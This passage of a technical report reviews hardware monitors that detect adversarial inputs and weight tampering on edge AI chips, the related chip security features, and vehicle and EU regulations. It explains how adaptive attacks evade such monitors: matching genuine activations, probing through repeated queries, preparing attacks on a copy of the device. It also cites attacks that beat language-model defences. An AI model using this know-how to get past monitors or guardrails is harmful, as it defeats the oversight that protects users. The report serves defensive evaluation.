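The power signal may also carry more information than TERMon's eight summaries. A microcontroller processes numbers one after another, so its power trace can in principle reflect every value that enters the last layer, while the summaries discard most of those values. However, AdvScan's narrow filter discards most of the trace, and Paul and Zuzak describe the separation between filtered traces as "not perfect".

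The decision rules make the gap harder to explain. AdvScan's threshold, calculated correctly, flags only inputs nearly five standard deviations from normal, so it should miss many attacks unless they differ greatly from normal inputs. The looser formula printed in the paper doesn't fit the reported lack of false alarms, as explained earlier. Running both monitors on the same network and images would show how much of the gap is real.

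### What counts as an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that an attacker designs for a finished defence, knowing how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that only the threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker can know and do, should restrict the attack. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack.

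The paper also recommends combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack evades a detector on the first 50 of 100 images and another evades it on the last 50. Each attack succeeds on half the images, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on all 100.

This standard emerged after detectors repeatedly failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. One attacker didn't know about the detector, another knew its design but not its trained values, and the third knew both. Six detectors performed much worse than their designers believed, even against the first attacker. All ten failed against the third. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

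One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time with changes to the digits that were only about 10% larger.

The failures have a common cause, which is that a few measurements constrain an attacker very little. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change all of them. For small changes, holding one measurement constant rules out only one direction of change. A monitor with eight measurements therefore leaves at least 3,064 directions open, and AdvScan's single similarity value leaves at least 3,071. This count doesn't prove that an evading image exists within the permitted limit.

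The detectors had also learned features specific to particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that no known property distinguishes all adversarial images from ordinary ones. Detectors that worked directly on pixels detected weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the image features that Bouhlal and Brust found almost perfect against FGSM and PGD. They cite earlier work in which frequency features detected up to 90% of such gradient-based attacks but did worse against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images.

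A detector can withstand an attack because the attack was badly designed. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that uses dropout, which switches off random units, it still caught 60% of adversarial images. They then corrected a flaw in how they had formulated the attack and evaded the detector 98% of the time. The evading photographs needed changes about five times larger than before, though people still couldn't see them. Paul and Zuzak's comparison of AdvScan with earlier methods lists a 2017 detector that relies partly on dropout at 92.6% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure performance against the later attack.

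### Why testing against an adaptive attack isn't always enough

By 2020 designers tested almost every new defence against adaptive attacks, but many of the tests were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

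Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had used, but no single attack worked on every defence. They concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of test. They also thought some of the underlying ideas might still help if a strong evaluation supported them.

They found that many detectors fail when an altered image produces nearly the same internal values as a genuine image of the wrong class. If an altered image of a cat produces the same values in a layer as a real image of a dog, a hardware monitor that reads only that layer cannot tell them apart. The layer's zero counts would also match, and so would its power draw, apart from noise and leftover effects of earlier computation.

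Recent work shows the same problem with designers' own tests. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial patches and an attack built to evade it. The attack didn't target two rival detectors, but it also reduced their detection rates well below those their designers had reported against informed attackers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defences differed widely against adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed one called SAC but hardly affected another called PAD.

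Language-model defences have done no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which found attack success rates above 90% against twelve published defences, and a separate study, which found rates above 50% against eight others.

Some defences do survive adaptive tests, but they have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two such defences. Adversarial training, which teaches the network with adversarial images, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives a mathematical guarantee, but typically only against changes too small for a person to notice. Classifying many copies of every frame would also be difficult on a small edge chip.

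### AdvScan's own test of an informed attacker

Paul and Zuzak did test an attacker who knows AdvScan's threshold and can see its p-values. The attacker starts with a large change to the image, as much as half the brightness range for FGSM and PGD, and weakens it until AdvScan stops flagging the image. The researchers then check whether the network still gives a wrong answer. In 500 reported runs, no image both fooled the network and escaped detection. (The paper also gives the number of runs as 20,500, apparently by mistake.)

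This attacker uses the monitor's detection result only to decide when to stop. The attacker chooses which pixels to change using only the network, so the power signal never influences the direction of the change.

A simplified example shows what such a search can miss. Suppose an attacker can alter two properties of an image, *u* and *v*. The network answers wrongly when *u* is at least 1. The power reading shifts by *u* − *v*, and the monitor flags any shift larger than 0.5 in either direction.

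| Change to the image | Wrong answer? | Shift in power | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 2, *v* = 0 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| *u* = 1, *v* = 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| *u* = 0.4, *v* = 0 | No | 0.4 | No |
| *u* = 1, *v* = 1 | Yes | 0 | No |

An attacker who only weakens the change tries the first three rows and concludes that evasion is impossible, without trying the fourth, which evades the monitor. A combination like the one in the fourth row may or may not exist for real images within the permitted limit, and AdvScan's test didn't include a search for one.

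The test also adds little to AdvScan's main result. If AdvScan flags almost every image that fools the network, an attack weakened enough to escape detection will almost always be too weak to fool the network. The search also used coarse steps, dropping the limit for FGSM and PGD from 0.05 straight to 0.01. If an image needed a change of 0.03 to fool the network, the search skipped the range where the attack only just worked.

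The 500 runs may represent very few images, since the paper describes using one representative digit and one representative photograph. FGSM and PGD, as the paper defines them, contain no randomness, so repeating them on one image should produce the same altered image each time. Paul and Zuzak attribute differences between runs to a "randomized perturbation process" but don't describe it. Without such a process, the repetitions would mainly measure noise in the power readings.

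### Are physical signals harder to evade?

Defenders have good reasons to expect the detection results to hold against an attacker who knows the monitor. Power readings are noisy, so the attacker can't predict exactly what the monitor will measure. No simple formula connects the pixels to the power trace, so it is hard to calculate how a small change to the image would affect the reading. A remote attacker can't see the trace, and breaking into the host software gives no control over a separate monitoring board. The attacker also can't fake the signal directly, because it comes from the same computation that has to produce the wrong answer.

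Han, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe similar arguments for monitors that detect malicious programs from a microcontroller's power draw. They then built a copy of the monitored system, prepared their attack on the copy, and evaded the detector in every case they tested. *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace* (2024) also describes using a substitute model against a detector that uses power draw to find malicious circuits. Neither attack involved adversarial images. An attacker who can rewrite a program or add circuitry has more control over power draw than one who can only change pixels, so these results weaken the defenders' argument but don't refute it for AdvScan.

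Noise in the readings gives the monitor only limited protection, because the threshold must be loose enough not to flag normal inputs, whose readings are noisy too. AdvScan's threshold, calculated correctly, is 4.68 standard deviations from the average. If an altered image gives readings that average two standard deviations from normal, noise would have to push a reading another 2.68 standard deviations to trigger a flag. Even if the noise were as large as the entire normal spread, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

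The missing formula may not matter much either. Activations determine most of the data-dependent power draw, and an attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects them. An image that produces nearly the same activations as a real photo of a dog should also produce a similar power trace. Nobody seems to have measured how close the match has to be. On a chip that rounds activations to 8 bits, slightly different values can become identical, which would make matching easier.

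Keeping the trace secret helps only if the attacker can't get a similar device. Paul and Zuzak's threat model includes an attacker who owns the model or trains a substitute by querying it, and both of their microcontrollers are ordinary commercial parts that an attacker could buy. An attack prepared on one board may not work on another, though. Meyers's reconstruction of private images from voltage traces, described earlier, transferred well between boards of one type but much less well between larger ones.

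An attacker without a copy could try repeated queries. If AdvScan withholds each suspicious answer, anyone who can submit inputs and see whether an answer appears can tell which inputs the monitor flagged. Running the monitor in the background would hide this information.

Defenders can respond by storing past queries and looking for suspiciously similar ones. This suits an online service better than a camera, whose successive frames are normally almost identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS could beat its detector only by adding a lot of visible noise. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) found that adaptive attacks can also get around defences that change their response to queries, so those defences have to adapt too. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), researchers have largely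 neglected adaptive attacks by people without access to the model, so the strength of these defences remains uncertain.

Outside researchers do not appear to have published any study that optimised adversarial inputs against a monitor that reads a neural network's power, emissions or event counts. Sato and colleagues claim that SentinelAI's detection rate fell only from 97.4% to 93.5% under a "fully adaptive" attack, while a detector that used activations alone lost 37.8 percentage points. They do not describe the attack, so the claim is very weak evidence. TERMon's designers excluded attackers who try to evade it and left them to future work, so its 16% detection rate could be even lower against such an attacker.

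Combining signals could still help, because an attacker's image would have to pass several checks at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* makes this argument about independent signals. Power and activations are only partly independent, because the activations affect how much power the chip draws. An image that matched a genuine image's activations closely enough could pass both checks.

Researchers do test defences against adaptive attackers when the attacker is the one measuring power. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence that disturbs the data an eavesdropper obtains from power readings. The strongest disturbance affected the eavesdropper most, and under it one of the eavesdropper's models was right 45.5% of the time. Retraining on similarly disturbed data raised this to 56.5%. The paper therefore does not claim that the defence is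 secure against an adaptive attacker.

### What a convincing test would include

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, together with the problems in the hardware studies, suggest several requirements:

- The test attacker knows how the monitor works, has a copy of the device, and tries to fool the network and the monitor at the same time. The researchers state what the attacker can measure and how many attempts they get.
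- The attack works when there is no limit on the change. Such an attacker could simply submit a real photograph of a dog, which the monitor should accept. If the attack still fails, the fault lies in the attack.
- The researchers use several strong attacks and count an image as a miss if any of them succeeds. FGSM alone isn't enough.
- They report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at whatever lower rate the product needs. They also state how many inputs were harmless, how many were adversarial, and how many fooled the network.
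- The harmless inputs include the network's ordinary mistakes, unusual scenes and video frames in their original order. For power monitors, the tests also cover different temperatures and ageing hardware.
- The tests go beyond handwritten digits. The detector that worked best on digits in Carlini and Wagner's study was useless on colour photographs.
- The researchers prepare attacks on one device and test them on others of the same type.
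- They publish their code, altered images and raw measurements so that another group can try to break the monitor. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers hadn't released the code.

Testing a million altered images against AdvScan this way could take less than two hours on one microcontroller. AdvScan's on-chip version produces a result in about 2.6 milliseconds, and sending a small colour photograph over an 8-megabit-per-second link takes about 3 milliseconds.

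## What do current chips provide, and what do the rules require?

Edge AI chips on sale in 2026 offer secure boot, encrypted memory and sensors that detect voltage, clock and temperature attacks. STMicroelectronics and NVIDIA don't list a detector for adversarial inputs among the security features of their edge chips. The main European rules don't require a hardware detector either. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to address adversarial inputs where appropriate, but that duty doesn't begin until December 2027.

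### What chip makers document

The STM32N6, the camera chip described in the first section, has encryption engines on its accelerator's bus that let weights and activations stay encrypted in memory, according to *System security*, a chapter of its reference manual. Each request to memory also carries a number that identifies its source, and a firewall in front of each memory blocks requests with the wrong number. One supplier's network therefore can't read or overwrite another's. The firewalls can't stop Rowhammer, which flips bits without requesting access to them, or an intruder who controls the operating system that configures the firewalls.

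Device makers have to switch on some of this protection themselves. According to STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025), the chip arrives with secure boot deactivated. Until the device maker burns a set of one-way fuses, the boot program checks the signature on the software it loads but runs the software even if the signature is wrong. Tamper detectors are also off by default, and the certified configuration lets the maker leave them off, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether a camera built around the chip would react to a voltage glitch.

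If a tamper detector goes off, the chip erases the secrets in its battery-backed memory. This protects encryption keys but doesn't correct an answer that the disturbance has already changed.

Error correction covers little of the chip's memory. The feature list in STMicroelectronics' data sheet, *STM32N647xx STM32N657xx* (2024), mentions it for 192 KB of fast memory meant for urgent code and data, but not for the main 4.2 MB of on-chip memory, which has far more room for weights and activations.

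A related family, the STM32MP25, has more detectors. The module maker Digi lists monitors for the core and processor supply voltages, stopped or overly fast clocks, temperature, and faults in the encryption circuits. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026) warns that general-purpose microcontrollers are not the best choice against the most advanced physical attacks, and suggests adding a secure element, a small chip hardened against tampering. A secure element can guard the keys, but the network would still run on the less protected chip.

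### Encrypted memory can still hold wrong weights

NVIDIA's Jetson boards also support secure boot and, like the STM32N6, enforce it with one-way fuses. By default, the memory controller on Jetson Orin and Thor encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back, according to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*. NVIDIA presents this as protection against hardware snooping and doesn't mention an integrity check.

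The encryption method, AES-XTS, works on blocks of 16 bytes and adds no tag that would reveal a change. If Rowhammer flips one bit of an encrypted block, all 16 bytes decrypt to unpredictable values. In a network with 8-bit weights, the accelerator would receive 16 random weights:

| | Without encryption | With AES-XTS |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by one flip | 1 | Usually all 16 in the block |
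| Attacker's control over the new values | Flips one known bit | None |
| Typical total change, for weights near zero | 128 steps, if the top bit flips | About 1,000 steps |

Encryption makes it much harder to install a backdoor, because a backdoor depends on precise changes, but it also lets a single flipped bit do more damage. Encryption does not protect against an intruder who changes the weights through ordinary software, because the controller encrypts whatever that software writes.

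NVIDIA's specification for its DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit for vehicles includes a separate safety microcontroller, the Renesas U2A16, whose cores can run in lockstep. A microcontroller like this could receive a monitor's alarm and hand control to a backup system, but its lockstep doesn't check the neural network's outputs.

NXP, which makes the i.MX processors, takes a similar approach. In *Rethinking Security for Edge AI*, NXP employees Bos and Sawyer recommend secure boot, encrypted models, memory encryption and isolation between programs. They treat manipulated inputs as a separate threat that needs new, specialised protection. They also suggest protecting AI accelerators with techniques from encryption chips, such as integrity checks for on-chip memory.

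The feature closest to the weight checks described earlier is in an embedded processor that Microchip doesn't present as an AI chip. Microchip's *Security Features* lists a circuit that checks the integrity of memory, including external DRAM, with hashes as strong as SHA-256. A device maker could use it to recheck a model's weights while the network runs.

### What safety standards ask of carmakers

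ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It assigns each safety goal a level from A (least strict) to D (strictest), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

One of its measures, the single-point fault metric, is the share of hardware failures that can't cause harm on their own, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism controls them:

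coverage = 1 − Σ*λ*(uncovered) / Σ*λ*

Here *λ* is the expected rate of each kind of failure. The target is at least 90% for level B, 97% for level C and 99% for level D. If the relevant parts of a chip have 500 failures per billion hours of operation, then at level D no more than five of them may be dangerous faults that escape the safety mechanisms. A separate metric covers hidden faults, such as a broken comparator that causes no trouble until something else fails.

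The standard also limits how long the vehicle may take to respond:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time in which an unhandled fault could lead to a dangerous event. If that interval is 100 milliseconds and the camera records 30 frames per second, TERMon's two-of-three rule would leave the vehicle little or no time to react. When a fault occurs just after one frame, the next three frames come about 33, 67 and 100 milliseconds later. If TERMon flags the first two, about 33 milliseconds remain, but if it misses either one, no time remains. A test that runs every few minutes, as LM-Fix can, would be far too slow.

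ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI in vehicles. It covers random hardware faults, design errors, and cases in which a network works as built but still gives an inadequate answer, for instance because its training data contained too few night scenes. Manufacturers have to set safety requirements for the AI, show that their data and tests support those requirements, and monitor how the system performs on the road. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity engineering for vehicles.

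### Why 99% coverage says little about attacks

Coverage is an average weighted by how often each fault occurs naturally. If a chip catches 990 of 1,000 equally likely faults, a random fault has a 1% chance of going undetected, but an attacker who can reliably cause one of the other ten will go undetected every time. Real attackers can't always aim that well, but in the pulse tests on Intel's accelerator, aiming at a sensitive spot made severe failures far more common.

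ISO 26262 normally treats combinations of three or more independent faults as safe because they are so unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker may be able to cause such a combination on purpose.

An adversarial input doesn't count as a hardware fault. Two lockstep cores that process the same altered road sign will produce the same wrong output, and even a chip with 100% fault coverage would not flag it.

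Mechanisms that handle accidental faults can still help against attackers. STMicroelectronics recommends redundancy, error detection and monitoring for both accidental faults and deliberate clock and power glitches. A manufacturer that wants to rely on these mechanisms for security needs separate tests in which the tester chooses the faults, as an attacker would.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

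The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which they may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attackers who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It requires makers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to AI-specific threats, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

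*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes in the data. A monitor might help with both, but evidence that it helps with one doesn't show that it helps with the other. TERMon, for example, caught most harmful random weight changes but few adversarial images.

Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention hardware monitors, so a maker could use adversarial training, a second sensor or a software detector instead. The list of AI-specific threats doesn't include bit flips in a deployed model, but deliberately induced ones would fall under the general duty to resist attackers. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually make robustness claims easier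 to compare.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A camera system that identifies people in a crowd can be high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An amendment in 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates, which are shown below with those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

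| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act | Article 15 for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties, including conformity assessment |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act | Article 15 for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

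### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more edge devices, because it applies whether or not they use AI. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to another device or a network. That includes an ordinary internet-connected doorbell camera.

The reporting duties already apply. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the online system manufacturers use to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

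According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, these duties apply whatever the date of sale, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but must report those they learn about. A runtime monitor could alert them to a problem, for example by revealing that someone is changing the weights on many cameras. One alarm would rarely be enough to establish one, because so many alarms are false. It is less clear whether a sticker that fools a camera counts as an exploited vulnerability.

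From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires new products to protect stored data and programs against unauthorised changes and to report corruption. An exact check of the weights fits this requirement much better than a detector for unusual activations. Products must also be secure by default, so a camera maker could hardly justify leaving the STM32N6's secure boot switched off. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that cybersecurity conformity assessments for new products begin at the same time. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the maker's declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection.

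The AI Act leaves detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts them. UN Regulation No. 155 instead requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life.

### NIST's argument for constant updating

On June 9, 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, publicised a mathematical argument that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt to an AI system. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes this argument by adapting a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

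The main proof has four steps:

1. Pick a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, so together they can output only finitely many prompts.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. For some forbidden prompt *x*, it must therefore be true that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs *x*.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one and output *x*.
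4. The search program has to store *n*, but this takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits and still outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can't prove it.

The theorem alone doesn't show that a harmful prompt can get past every filter, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether *x* is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, even though it couldn't prove such statements. Successful adaptive attacks on published defences are better evidence that useful filters tend to fail.

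Vassilev counts monitoring among the guardrails and extends the result to all AI architectures, but the attacks in the paper are text prompts to language models. The paper doesn't test hardware monitors or predict how many attacks one would miss. It also gives no reason to doubt an exact check of a model's weights, which detects whether the numbers have changed without interpreting any input.

NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their defences and prepare to recover quickly when a defence fails. This is ongoing work for security teams, and a circuit that checks each inference can't replace it.

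A monitor built into a chip is harder to update than a software filter. A manufacturer could send TERMon new thresholds in a small signed file, but these might not help if attackers learned to keep all eight of its measurements within range. The monitor would then need different measurements, which an update can add to software or an FPGA, but a fixed circuit would have to be replaced with a new chip.
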